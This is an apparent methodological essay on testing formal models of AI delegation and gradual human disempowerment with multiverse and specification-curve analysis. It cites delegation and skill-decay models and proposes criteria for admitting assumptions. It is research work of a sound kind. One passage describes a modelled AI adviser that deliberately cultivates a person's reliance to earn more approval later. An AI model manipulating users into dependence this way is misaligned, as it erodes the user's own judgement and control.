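# Choosing defensible assumptions when testing formal models of AI delegation and human disempowerment

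## What a specification space is and why formal models of disempowerment need one

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI systems take over more work and more decisions, without any system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the concept in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that they contrasted it with older accounts of catastrophe in which AI systems take control suddenly. The reasoning is roughly that governments depend on citizens for taxes and staff, and firms depend on people as workers and customers, so officials and managers have a reason to heed what people want. If AI systems come to supply the labour, that reason weakens, even if nobody intends it.

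Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the decisions that shape their lives, which goes well beyond delegating decisions or work to AI systems. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the path from delegation to disempowerment into four steps: authority passes to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They ask for a separate argument at each step, since people who delegate may still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Because a missing step can go unnoticed in a verbal account, some researchers have begun to write the argument as mathematics or as a simulation.

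### What a formal model does

A formal model is a set of definitions and rules from which a conclusion follows, sometimes by proof. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, describes collective decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups able to settle a choice. From the model's structure, the report identifies an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is what a complete loss of collective agency would look like in the model, but the existence of the end state does not establish how likely any society is to reach it.

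Other modellers use agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many agents that follow stated rules and affect one another. Astobiza (2025), in *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, simulated a society of cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators" over 157,097 iterations. The accompanying essay, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, links the results to a shrinking space for human agency. But the simulated agents are artificial, so the conclusion about human agency is an interpretation added to the results.

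A smaller model shows more clearly how much can hang on one rule. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow one person who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI system. Write $\theta$ for the person's skill, between 0 and 1, and $p$ for the share of tasks delegated. A dot over a symbol marks its rate of change over time. In the main version of the model, the person's skill grows with practice and fades with delegation:

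$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\,[(1-\theta)(1-p) - \Delta\,\theta p]$$

Here $\Delta$ is how strongly skill decays without practice. The person delegates more whenever the AI system's expected error is smaller than their own:

$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2]$$

In this second equation, $\theta_a$ is the AI system's skill and $\kappa$ is how fast delegation habits adjust.

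Huang and Vishnoi's plots use $\theta_a = 0.5$, $\Delta = 2$, $\kappa = 3$ and a person who starts at skill 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. If delegation stays at 30%, skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. If delegation responds to performance, skill rises briefly, then falls towards zero as the person practises less and delegation climbs towards 100%. Only the rule for delegation differs between the two runs. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that fixed delegation has a single stable outcome, whereas adaptive delegation has two, and the starting point determines which one a person reaches.

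The model describes one learner's skill, not what happens to a whole society. But its rule for delegation is a clear example of a decision point, a place in a model where the modeller has a choice of assumptions.

### Where the assumptions lie

Modeling disempowerment requires many choices, and the most important ones fall into four groups. One group is assumptions about competition, which determine how strongly rivals push each other to automate. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), every firm can see that automation reduces workers' income, and therefore the spending all firms rely on, but the firms still automate more than they would if they coordinated.

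Oversight cost is the money, time or speed given up to keep effective human review of delegated work. A software company whose engineers can check AI-written code may skip the check because it would delay a release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves. A model that equates the two assumes that organisations always oversee as much as they can.

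Institutional adaptation is how laws, regulators, firms and voters change as delegation spreads. In *From Firms to Computation* (2025), the rules for running an organisation compete, and a rule spreads when it performs better than average after subtracting monitoring and enforcement costs, so even elaborate oversight can spread if it improves cooperation enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes instead that institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, eventually leaving people with votes and formal authority but no actual power.

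The last family covers the agent's goals. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI adviser that can only give advice and earns reward whenever the person approves of an answer. Reliance on the adviser grows with use, so the adviser can earn more reward by building up reliance now to gain approval later. In one worked example, with the same reward in both cases, the adviser's best strategy never involves cultivating reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, so a modeller who picked fifteen for convenience would report that the adviser is harmless.

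All four families may rest on assumptions that a whole literature shares. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios differ in many other ways but assume uninterrupted technological progress. Varying competition or oversight cost will not expose such an assumption, because it stays the same in every version.

Unsurprisingly, then, models of delegation disagree. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) finds that delegation that makes sense for each user can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off, in this case by damaging shared standards of knowledge. Institutional norms can soften that result. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews evolutionary models and reports one in which delegation to a pre-defined agent is the most beneficial strategy in the long run. The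 two papers' models cover different situations, and each conclusion may be correct for its own. A reader who wants to know whether delegation leads to disempowerment learns little from either until someone shows which assumptions produce which answer.

A specification is one complete set of modelling choices that yields one result. It fixes, for example, the kind of competition, the oversight cost, the institutional response and the agents' goal. The specification space is the set of all specifications that a robustness test runs. Three options at each of four decision points give at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 specifications, and fewer if some options cannot sensibly go together. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, call this finite set the admissible multiverse and use "specification space" for the wider set from which the analyst draws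 it. Both their vocabulary and the method come from statistics.

### The method in statistics

Statisticians developed the method to deal with selective reporting. Turning raw data into a result takes a series of choices, which Short et al. (2026) describe as often methodologically defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory. If a researcher makes one set of choices and publishes one result, readers cannot tell whether another reasonable set would have produced a different result.

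Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed multiverse analysis, which means running an analysis under every combination of reasonable choices and reporting all the results. Their example was a pair of studies on whether fertility across the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity and politics, which reported opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. They found five choices that the original researchers could have made differently, including which cycle days count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. For the first study, these choices gave 180 combinations, 60 of which were inconsistent. The original analysis of religiosity had produced a p-value of 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the remaining 120 combinations, 7 gave a p-value below 0.05.

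In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations did so for religiosity, a result that is much harder to interpret from the count alone. Much of the variation came from how relationships were classified, and Steegen et al. point out that a better-worded question would have removed that choice. They set no threshold for calling a result robust. They also think the exercise is still needed when researchers preregister, or commit to an analysis before seeing the data, because preregistration fixes one path and leaves the others unexplored.

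Specification-curve analysis is a close variant. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020, set out three steps:

1. Identify the set of reasonable specifications, which for them means theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant ones.
2. Estimate all of them and plot the results in order of size, with the choices behind each result marked underneath.
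3. Test whether the results, taken together, are compatible with there being no effect at all.

They tried this on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions generated 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to twelve more for a feminine name, and most had the predicted sign, but only 37 specifications supported the finding at the usual level of significance. For the third step, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which destroys any real link between name and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications again on each shuffled dataset. Repeating this many times shows what the curve looks like under chance alone, so the real curve can be compared with it. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* distinguishes the method from multiverse analysis by two features, the plot and the use of inferential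 statistics.

### What changes when there is no dataset

The first two steps carry over to formal models with little trouble. A modeller can list the alternatives at each decision point, run every combination and see which choices change the result. The third step does not carry over, because it needs data to shuffle. In the hurricane study, all 1,728 specifications processed records of the same storms, but a formal model of disempowerment has no such dataset. Evidence may inform a parameter, such as how fast unused skills fade, but the modeller derives the result from the assumptions rather than estimating it from data.

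Sampling error therefore largely disappears. The two equations above give the same path every time from the same starting point. Simulations with random elements vary from run to run, so modellers execute the model many times and attach statistical guarantees to the quantities they track, as *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes. This remaining noise comes from the simulation and shrinks with more runs, and it has to be kept separate from disagreement between specifications. *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems* (2013) defines the set of systems that an agent-based model can generate by its updating rules, parameter values, starting conditions and random number generator seeds. The first three can be decision points. A seed is not an assumption about the world, so runs that differ only in their seeds count as one specification.

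If people end up disempowered in 60 of 81 specifications, 74% is the share of listed specifications with that result, not the probability of disempowerment. Even for statistical analyses, Saraceno and Calcagnì do not assume that specifications are a random sample from a larger population of analyses, and they warn that how often a result occurs among them has no direct probabilistic interpretation. A formal model gives even less basis for reading the share as a probability, because it has no observations. Saraceno and Calcagnì also require every specification to address a common target. Otherwise, two results may differ only because they answer different questions.

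The change with the worst consequences is that a single assumption can contain the conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the share of labour income that goes to people:

$$P_h = \frac{w_h L_h}{w_h L_h + w_{AGI} L_{AGI}}$$

where $w$ is a wage, $L$ an amount of labour, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The paper takes from its own earlier economic model the premise that human wages fall as AGI labour grows, gives the fall an exponential form, and concludes that human economic power collapses. Of course it does. Once the human wage heads for zero, so does $P_h$, unless the income of AGI labour shrinks at least as fast. One could vary the number of workers or the speed of the decline across hundreds of specifications and find collapse in every one. The agreement would look like robustness and would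 only show that nobody had varied the line that mattered. An analyst of real wages is in a better position, because the data could turn out to contradict the assumed decline.

Some derived conclusions are less empty than this. The two stable outcomes in Huang and Vishnoi's model emerge from the interaction of its two equations. They aren't apparent in either equation alone, and establishing them took a proof. But someone has to check how much of the conclusion was already contained in each assumption.

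Modellers already use a related method called robustness analysis. *Grounds for trust* (2019) describes it in the philosopher Michael Weisberg's sense, in which researchers look for a behaviour shared by a group of similar but distinct models. Its example compares two epidemic simulations with the same starting conditions, one of which uses a detailed synthetic population of Italy. Such a comparison depends on how many different models people happen to have built, whereas a specification space deliberately fills in the missing combinations of assumptions.

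Searches up to October 2026 found no published multiverse analysis of a disempowerment model, so anyone who runs one is adapting the method from statistics without an established example to follow. The method's limits still apply. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis in computational social science, presents it as a tool for understanding uncertainty within the "small world" of a model's assumptions, not as a safeguard against reasonable criticism from outside it.

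Huang and Vishnoi's own checks are probably the closest published equivalent. They report that their qualitative results hold when AI performance is uneven or misperceived, when the learner has other objectives or several skills, when people learn from the AI system while delegating, and when the dynamics between people and the system are richer. They present these as separate extensions of one baseline. Combining them as five yes-or-no choices would give 32 specifications, and an effect that survives each change alone might still fail under two of them together.

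## Stating the claim and setting the grounds for admitting an assumption

Whether an assumption belongs in the specification space depends on the claim being tested, so the modeller has to write that claim down first. This target claim should be stated exactly, with its outcome measure, time span and scope. Its counterpart in statistics is the estimand, the quantity a study is meant to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) argues that stating this quantity precisely connects statistical evidence to theory.

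*Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) proposes that students start by asking which quantity would answer their question if they knew the whole population distribution. A modeller of disempowerment can similarly imagine a complete record of every decision and every person's wishes over the next fifty years, and ask which entry would answer their question.

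*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the rule "No model before target" because the target determines which assumptions are relevant. The same cancer patients' records can be used to study survival, disease progression or length of treatment. A delegation model can also be used to answer different questions, and how quickly staff forget their skills matters a great deal for whether an office could take its work back but hardly at all for how many decisions somebody reviewed this year.

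### What "losing influence" could mean

Suppose a city's planning office decides 1,000 building applications a month. At first, staff review all of them, and 850 decisions match what residents want. Ten years later, an AI system makes the decisions, staff review 100, and 900 match. The share of decisions people review has fallen from 100% to 10%, while the share that match what residents want has risen from 85% to 90%. A model of this office could support either "people lost influence" or "people gained influence", depending on which share the modeller reports.

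The second share has a further problem. If residents favour 90% of applications, a system that approves everything also scores 90%. To see whether residents have any influence, one has to ask what would happen if they wanted something else. Let $w$ be what residents want for an application (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and $d$ the decision. A measure closer to influence is

$$I = \Pr(d=1 \mid \text{set } w=1) - \Pr(d=1 \mid \text{set } w=0)$$

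where "set" means that the modeller changes the wish from outside and lets the model run. For the system that approves everything, $I = 1 - 1 = 0$. The word "set" also deals with a system that talks residents into wanting what it was going to decide anyway. Such a system would score well on agreement, but changing the residents' wishes by hand would leave its decisions where they were.

Neither share measures whether the office could reverse the delegation. If it has dismissed its planners, it may need years to hire and train new ones. Disempowerment means a lasting loss, so a claim about it has to state whether the loss can be reversed. The claim also has to limit the time and money a reversal may take, because almost anything is reversible with an unlimited budget.

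The time span can also reverse a result. In a numerical solution of Huang and Vishnoi's adaptive run, skill rises from 0.40 to a peak of about 0.43, then falls below 0.40 before time 4 in the model's units. A modeller who stopped the run at time 3 would report that delegation had made the person more skilled.

Claims also differ in strength. Showing that loss of influence can happen takes only one defensible specification in which it does. The claim that it must happen is refuted by one defensible specification in which it doesn't. Showing that it usually happens requires some way of weighting the specifications, which the list doesn't provide. For the first two claims, a single questionable specification among the 81 can therefore decide the result, so it deserves far more scrutiny than the other 80.

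Clinical trials have a checklist that helps with the rest. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) describes the five components of an estimand that the pharmaceutical industry has widely adopted. They carry over to a model of delegation fairly well:

| Component | In a drug trial | In a model of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which patients | Whose influence: a city's residents, a firm's staff, all voters |
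| Treatments | A new drug against an old one | Delegation against no delegation, or against delegation with compulsory review |
| Endpoint | Survival at five years | Ability to take decisions back at year twenty |
| Summary measure | A difference in averages | The average resident, or the tenth with least influence |
| Intercurrent events | A patient stops taking the drug | A regulator withdraws the AI system halfway through |

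The row on treatments is easy to forget, but it matters because residents may have had little say over planning before any AI system arrived. Without a comparison, a modeler would count that as a loss. A full target claim for the planning office might read: "In every admitted specification, a city that hands its planning decisions to AI systems is unable, twenty years later, to return them to its own staff within two years at its normal budget, whereas a city that kept its planners could do so."

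Even a carefully stated claim can change when the results are interpreted. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) distinguishes between the estimand that a study's objective calls for, the one its analysis addresses, and the one its interpretation refers to. It compares the three to define an error it calls identity slippage. A modeller who simulates the share of decisions reviewed and concludes that people can no longer regain control has made this kind of error.

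### When an alternative is worth running

Writing down the claim makes it possible to reject candidate assumptions. *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) gives three conditions for a relevant sensitivity analysis, meaning a rerun under different assumptions to see whether the result holds. Tim Morris restates them briefly in *Many analyses*. The alternative analysis must target the same estimand, it must be able to give a different answer, and if the answers do differ, there must be some uncertainty about which one to bet on.

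Morris and colleagues illustrate the same-estimand condition with a trial that randomised 67,800 men to be invited or not invited to an ultrasound scan for aneurysms. Of the men invited, 20% declined. One analysis estimated the effect of being invited, and another estimated the effect among men who would have followed the protocol in either group. The two results can differ without casting doubt on either, because they estimate different effects. Replacing "share of decisions reviewed" with "share that follow residents' wishes" also changes what is being estimated, so it does not produce a new specification of the old claim.

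Some changes to an outcome measure are still acceptable. Morris and colleagues accept a trial's alternative definitions of "fever resolution" because the term was hard to define and each definition was meant to measure the same thing. By the same reasoning, a modeller could count a planning decision as reviewed after one minute of a planner's attention or after five. Both cut-offs are meant to separate a real review from a rubber stamp, and nobody knows which does it better.

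Morris reports that Sabine Hoffmann suggested at a workshop that one should judge variation among all results that would lead to the same headline, even if their estimands differ. He was not persuaded, and he adds that she may only have been thinking aloud. Her suggestion has some force here, since many readers will remember only "AI takes away human influence" from a paper. But a modeller can address it by building a separate specification space for each claim behind the headline, without pooling the answers.

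The condition about different answers rules out alternatives that look new but change nothing. Morris and colleagues imagine an exercise trial in which investigators use a standard test to compare average muscle strength in two groups, including only participants with complete data. The investigators then fill in the missing values with a statistical model that makes the same assumptions as the test and repeat the comparison. The results will be nearly identical, but their agreement is no more informative than getting the same result by running one analysis twice. When it is unclear whether two analyses could give different answers, Morris and colleagues advise trying to construct a dataset on which they disagree. A modeller can instead look for parameter values at which two alternative assumptions lead to different answers.

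Suppose AI labour earns a constant income equal to what people earn at the start, and human wages fall either as $e^{-0.1t}$ or as $1/(1+0.1t)$, with $t$ in years. People's share of labour income starts at 50% and goes to zero with either curve, so the choice of curve doesn't affect the claim "the share eventually collapses". It does determine whether "the share falls below 10% within thirty years" is true, because the share at year thirty is about 5% with the exponential curve and 20% with the other. Deciding whether to test the effect of replacing one curve with the other therefore requires knowing the claim as well as the equations.

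The condition about real doubt excludes alternatives that nobody would believe. In some trials, researchers randomise whole groups, such as clinics, rather than individuals, and an analysis that ignores the grouping is wrong. If it disagreed with a correct analysis, nobody would wonder which to trust, so Morris and colleagues would not run it. Researchers may still be unsure how best to account for the grouping, and then it makes sense to compare methods. In a delegation model, the condition would likewise exclude a specification in which human review takes no time, but allow a comparison of two competing estimates of how long a review takes.

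Morris and colleagues allow a rare exception for practical limits. In a trial of a chest-compression device, the best analysis would have accounted for ambulances, crews and ambulance stations together, but that might have required new methods and software, so the planned analysis accounted only for ambulances. Similarly, a modeller who wants to model AI agents that plan fifty years ahead, but can only compute five, can use the five-year version and note that it stands in for something better.

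These conditions assume that the modeller compares each alternative with one primary analysis. *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, a chapter on specification curves, recommends keeping a primary analysis, partly because readers find it easier to begin with a single model. A modeller without one should compare every pair of options at each decision point, which means six comparisons for four options.

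### Three statistical criteria, rewritten for models

Simonsohn and colleagues meant their three criteria for a reasonable specification for data analysis, and each needs some rewriting for a formal model.

Theoretical justification, the requirement that a specification be consistent with the underlying theory, needs the most care. In the hurricane study, the theory was that people find feminine names less threatening and take fewer precautions, and the data could still contradict it. In a model of disempowerment, the theory is itself made of assumptions. If "consistent with the theory" meant consistent with the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, only assumptions that lead to disempowerment would be admitted. A better criterion is that each assumption must be supported by a mechanism or an observation that somebody who doubts the conclusion could accept. This would admit the assumption that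 managers shift work to whichever of two workers makes fewer mistakes, but not the assumption that institutions fail to adapt if the only reason given is that people would otherwise keep control.

People will still disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. Simonsohn and colleagues expect this even among competent researchers, and they don't claim that their method will end such disputes, but it does help readers find the source of one. If two modellers each publish results for their whole list of reasonable assumptions, a reader can see whether they disagree about what belongs on the list or have merely reported different results from similar lists.

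Statistical validity has no direct equivalent for formal models, because much of it concerns error rates in samples. Three requirements can replace it: internal consistency, agreement with known facts, and a correct solution of the model.

A specification is internally consistent if its parts can all hold at once. Suppose someone simplifies Huang and Vishnoi's skill equation to $\dot\theta = (1-p) - \Delta p$, so that practice adds skill and delegation subtracts it at fixed rates. With 30% of tasks delegated and $\Delta = 2$, skill grows by 0.1 per unit of time, and a person who starts at 0.4 passes the maximum skill of 1 just after time 6. The original equation contains the factor $\theta(1-\theta)$, which keeps skill from passing 1. Options that are harmless separately can also contradict each other. For example, the same specification can't assume both that a planning office has no staff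 and that staff review 80% of its decisions.

To agree with known facts, a model started in the past has to arrive at something like the present. If a delegation rule, started in 2020, has every hospital in the world dispensing with radiologists by 2024, it has failed, whatever it implies about 2040. Passing this check can be weak evidence, because rival assumptions can predict nearly the same present. In Huang and Vishnoi's example, skill after one unit of time is about 0.437 if delegation is fixed and 0.425 if it adapts. Few tests of skill could detect that gap, yet the two runs end far apart. The share of tasks delegated is much more informative, because it stays at 30% under the fixed rule and has already reached about 36% under the adaptive one. The comparison with the present therefore has to include the quantity for which the rival assumptions' predictions differ most.

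A solution is correct if it follows from the model's assumptions rather than from the software. For example, a skill that decays at a rate of three times its current level, $\dot x = -3x$, should shrink smoothly to zero. But a crude program that updates the skill once per unit of time multiplies it by $-2$ at each step, so a skill of 0.4 becomes −0.8 and then 1.6. A smaller time step fixes this without changing the assumption. Models with more than one stable outcome should also be run from several starting points, because each run can reveal only one of those outcomes.

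Simonsohn and colleagues call specifications such as log(*x* + 1) and log(*x* + 1.1) redundant, and say a researcher should run only one of them. Rules in formal models can be redundant in a stricter sense, when they look different but are algebraically the same. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person delegates more when the gap in squared error, $(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2$, is positive. Another modeller might say that delegation depends on the gap in skill multiplied by the combined shortfall of person and machine, $(\theta_a - \theta)(2 - \theta - \theta_a)$. Multiplying out the brackets in both expressions gives the same result, so these are one assumption.

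Counting the same option twice distorts the share of options that lead to disempowerment. If one of three options does, the share is 33%, but entering that option twice under different names raises it to 50%.

Near-duplicate assumptions are harder to judge. If delegation depended on the plain gap in skill, $\theta_a - \theta$, the model would have the same resting points, because the factor that drops out is positive everywhere except at perfect skill. But the paths would differ, and so could the boundary between starting points that lead to high skill and those that lead to collapse. Using the plain gap is therefore redundant if the claim is that collapse is possible, but may not be if the claim is about how many people collapse.

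Morris thinks that requiring a specification to be neither invalid nor redundant sets a very low bar, and that specifications that clear it can still differ a lot in plausibility. He would like to give more weight to those with weaker or more plausible assumptions, but expects that any attempt to quantify plausibility would start an endless argument. This is a good reason to apply his condition about real doubt in addition to the three criteria.

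### What an unrealistic assumption is for

Every formal model leaves things out. A model of the planning office, for example, might contain no courts. Agreement with known facts therefore cannot mean that each assumption is literally true. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, distinguishes three purposes that a false-looking assumption can serve.

As a negligibility assumption, this means that courts exist but have almost no effect on the outcome. The modeller can check this by adding a version with courts and seeing whether the verdict on the claim changes, so both versions belong in the space.

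If the assumption that courts do not overturn planning decisions is a domain assumption, the model applies only to places where this is true. Courts then stay out of the space, and the target claim has to include the restriction. The uninterrupted technological progress that gradual scenarios share is probably best treated as a domain assumption too.

Leaving out courts is a heuristic assumption if the modeller does it to make the mathematics manageable and intends to add them later. Until courts are added, the result is unfinished and can't support conclusions about any city.

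Musgrave conjectures that assumptions change type under criticism, and that nobody notices unless the types are kept apart. Suppose a critic objects that courts do overturn planning decisions. The modeller replies that the model was only about places where they don't. When the critic asks which places those are, the modeller says that the model was only a first step. Each reply is reasonable, but the headline claim that cities are losing control has not changed, and nothing supports it any more. If the modeller writes the type next to each assumption before running the model, readers can see when it changes.

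*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes a similar evasion for whole models. A chameleon is a model whose assumptions have dubious connections to the real world, but whose conclusions people apply without enough criticism. Most chameleons begin as "bookshelf models", which only work out what follows from a set of assumptions, and Pfleiderer has no objection to those. Then others write "Q shows that X", where Q is the model's author, and forget that Q showed X only under certain assumptions. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders answer that all models are unrealistic, or that X should stand until data refute it.

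Pfleiderer's remedy is to filter theoretical models before applying them to the world. One asks whether a model's assumptions fit what people already know, and whether it leaves out forces that they have good reason to think important. A model of a radio spectrum auction in which all bidders are identical and equally informed would fail this test, however elegant its proof. For a specification space, an author has to apply the filter before admitting an assumption, because listing it as a live alternative makes a claim about the world that the author can't later excuse by calling the assumption a toy.

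Pfleiderer also points out that a skilled theorist can usually find assumptions that produce a given result. He values the exercise for showing what a result requires, and he doesn't accuse theorists of dishonesty. But if a model exists for almost any conclusion, the existence of a model that ends in disempowerment is very weak evidence of disempowerment, and the same is true of a model that ends well.

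### Friedman's defence

The best-known case against such filters is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on the method of economics. Mäki summarises its basic thesis in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, writing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and should not object to it because its assumptions are unrealistic. Friedman's famous example, which Evonomics reprints, is an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots by supposing that he rapidly calculates angles from formulas. He doesn't actually calculate them, but the prediction is good because a player who could not reach essentially the same result would not be an expert.

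Physicists get good answers for falling cannonballs by assuming that there is no air. If modellers had to defend every assumption as literally true, critics could reject any model just by calling it unrealistic.

But the defence gives less protection than its users tend to assume. Mäki finds two versions of it in the essay, a weaker one that realism doesn't matter and a stronger one that unrealistic assumptions are a virtue. He rejects both as general rules. A theory of the used-car market that assumes equally informed buyers and sellers leaves out an essential feature of that market. Friedman himself also judges assumptions by whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose at hand". He allows a theory of business to ignore the colour of businessmen's eyes but not their costs, because costs affect what they do. Musgrave goes further, arguing that Friedman's dictum that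 more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions is false of all three types of assumption.

The larger difficulty is that Friedman's test requires checkable predictions. Pfleiderer argues that even in economics the data rarely allow a clean test between models, so treating all models as equal until they are tested keeps bad ones in use. For disempowerment, the outcome that matters is decades away. The billiard example also relies on a record of success, since we trust the formulas because we have seen the player win. Nobody has seen how institutions behave over fifty years of delegating to AI systems, so an "as if" assumption about them has no such record.

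Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to Pfleiderer on different grounds. They would put a doubtful model through rigorous empirical testing wherever possible rather than reject it in advance. The objection is fair, because filtering assumptions depends on the modeller's judgement, and a modeller could throw out assumptions that are merely unfamiliar. Testing works for the parts of a delegation model that have consequences today, such as how quickly people hand over tasks after seeing an AI system do well, but it offers little help with the parts that only matter later. For those, a sensible compromise is to allow strange assumptions and exclude one only if it contradicts something already known and the verdict depends on it.

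### A test for each candidate

*Robustness Tests* (2019), a guide for students of econometrics, gives a fill-in list for anyone about to run a check. It asks what the analysis assumes, how the results would be wrong if the assumption failed, why one suspects that it might fail, which test or alternative analysis would reveal the problem, and what one will do if there is a problem. Anyone who cannot fill in the list should not run the test. For candidates for a specification space, four questions are enough:

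1. What is the reason for this assumption, stated without mentioning the result it gives?
2. What evidence supports it, and does that evidence come from a setting like the one in the target claim?
3. What must it match today?
4. What finding would remove it?

Huang and Vishnoi's rule that people delegate more when the machine outperforms them does well on these grounds. The reason for the rule is that people prefer fewer errors. The evidence would be records of how workers changed their habits after an AI system improved, preferably in the kind of office the claim is about. The rule must also match the current share of delegated tasks and its recent growth. A finding that delegation in that office follows management's orders, whatever the error rates, would rule out the assumption there.

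The assumption that unused skills never fade sets $\Delta$ to zero in the same model. The obvious reason for it is simplicity, which makes it a heuristic assumption in Musgrave's sense. It would have to match the performance of people who have gone without practice for some time, and any measured decline would rule it out. With $\Delta$ at zero, the skill equation has no term that can lower skill, so no specification with this assumption could show the loss being tested. An assumption that determines the result on its own needs direct evidence before it is admitted, and this applies equally to assumptions that guarantee collapse.

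The fact that earlier papers make an assumption does not answer any of the four questions. It may show that the assumption is convenient, or that a whole field has the same blind spot. An assumption with no other support should not be admitted until someone finds a reason for it.

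## Separating equivalent, nonequivalent and uncertain alternatives

Two assumptions can pass these four questions and still not belong in the same specification space. City managers might delegate planning decisions to reduce errors or to save money, and a modeller could find credible evidence for either motive. Including both and counting the results treats the choice between them as arbitrary, even though it may determine the outcome.

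The psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) wrote the main critique of this kind of pooling, *A Guide to the Multiverse*. Multiverse methods assume that the alternatives at each decision point are arbitrary, so that nobody has grounds for preferring one. Del Giudice and Gangestad found that researchers rarely justify this assumption in published analyses. If it is false for some alternatives, the analysis can obscure a real effect by including specifications that nobody should have run.

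### How alternatives fail to be equivalent

Measurement nonequivalence arises when some measures track the intended concept better than others. Psychologists quantify this with a validity coefficient, the correlation between a measure and the concept. If four indicators each have a validity of 0.60, their sum has a validity of 0.83, because their errors partly cancel. Using one indicator will therefore tend to produce a smaller effect than using the sum, and this difference is predictable. In a study of adolescents' well-being and technology use, one full 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflected true differences rather than measurement error, while a single item had a reliability of about 0.14. The study's specification space still included more than 15,000 shortened measures.

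Effect nonequivalence arises when specifications estimate different effects. Del Giudice and Gangestad describe a hypothetical study of whether inflammation causes depression, in which inflammation acts both directly and by causing pain. An analysis that controls for pain estimates the direct effect, and one that doesn't estimates the total effect. Both estimates can be correct, and they need not match.

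Specifications are nonequivalent in power or precision when they estimate the same effect but some are much noisier. One team compared two drugs in 9,216 versions of a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies. Depending on the inclusion rules, each version included between 5 and 42 studies. A version with 5 studies can easily miss an effect that a version with 42 detects, and this disagreement is not evidence that the effect is fragile.

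Del Giudice and Gangestad don't claim that these three kinds are exhaustive. They mention outlier rules, variable transformations and the choice of statistical model as other places to look.

### What to do with each type

Once the modeller has compared the alternatives at a decision point, the decision falls into one of three types, and each calls for a different treatment:

| Type | What the modeller knows | Treatment | Example from the planning office |
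|---|---|---|---|
| E (equivalent) | No option is better, and the answers should agree | Pool them in one space | Two cut-offs for what counts as a review, if few reviews fall between them |
| N (nonequivalent) | One option is worse, or answers another question | Exclude it, or run it apart | Measuring residents' influence by how often decisions match their wishes |
| U (uncertain) | The options may well give different answers, and nobody knows which is right | Explore them in separate spaces | Whether managers delegate to reduce errors or to save money |

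Types E and U are easy to confuse because in both cases the modeller can't name a better option. But Type E requires a positive reason to think that the choice won't matter, and not knowing which option is better isn't such a reason. For example, the cut-off for a real review could be one minute of a planner's attention or five. In an office that receives 1,000 applications a month, planners might spend at least a minute on 100. If only 5 of those 100 take less than five minutes, the share reviewed is 10% with the one-minute cut-off and 9.5% with the five-minute one, so the decision is Type E. If 60 of them take less than five minutes, the shares are 10% and 4%, and the modeller has to find out what a planner can check in three minutes.

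The modeller expects Type E options to give the same answer and runs them to confirm it. This seems to conflict with Morris and colleagues' condition that an alternative must be able to give a different answer, but the options are redundant only when agreement is certain in advance.

### How quickly unjustified options take over

Specifications multiply, so a few bad options do a lot of damage. With $k$ decision points, $m$ options at each and one justified option at each, the justified share of the space is

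$$\frac{1}{m^k}$$

If only one option is justified at each of five decision points, then with two options per point, 1 of the 32 possible specifications (3%) is justified. With three options per point, the share is 1 in 243 (0.4%). The median result across all specifications therefore reflects almost only the unjustified ones.

Having only one justified option at each decision point is an extreme case, but milder cases are also bad. If one of the three options is unjustified at each of four decision points, only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 81 specifications are free of unjustified assumptions. The other 65, about 80%, contain at least one, even though two thirds of the options are justified.

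Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that a larger space of specifications seems more exhaustive and authoritative while the informative part of it shrinks. Critics later made a similar complaint about a space of 3.6 billion specifications in political science.

### The simulated study

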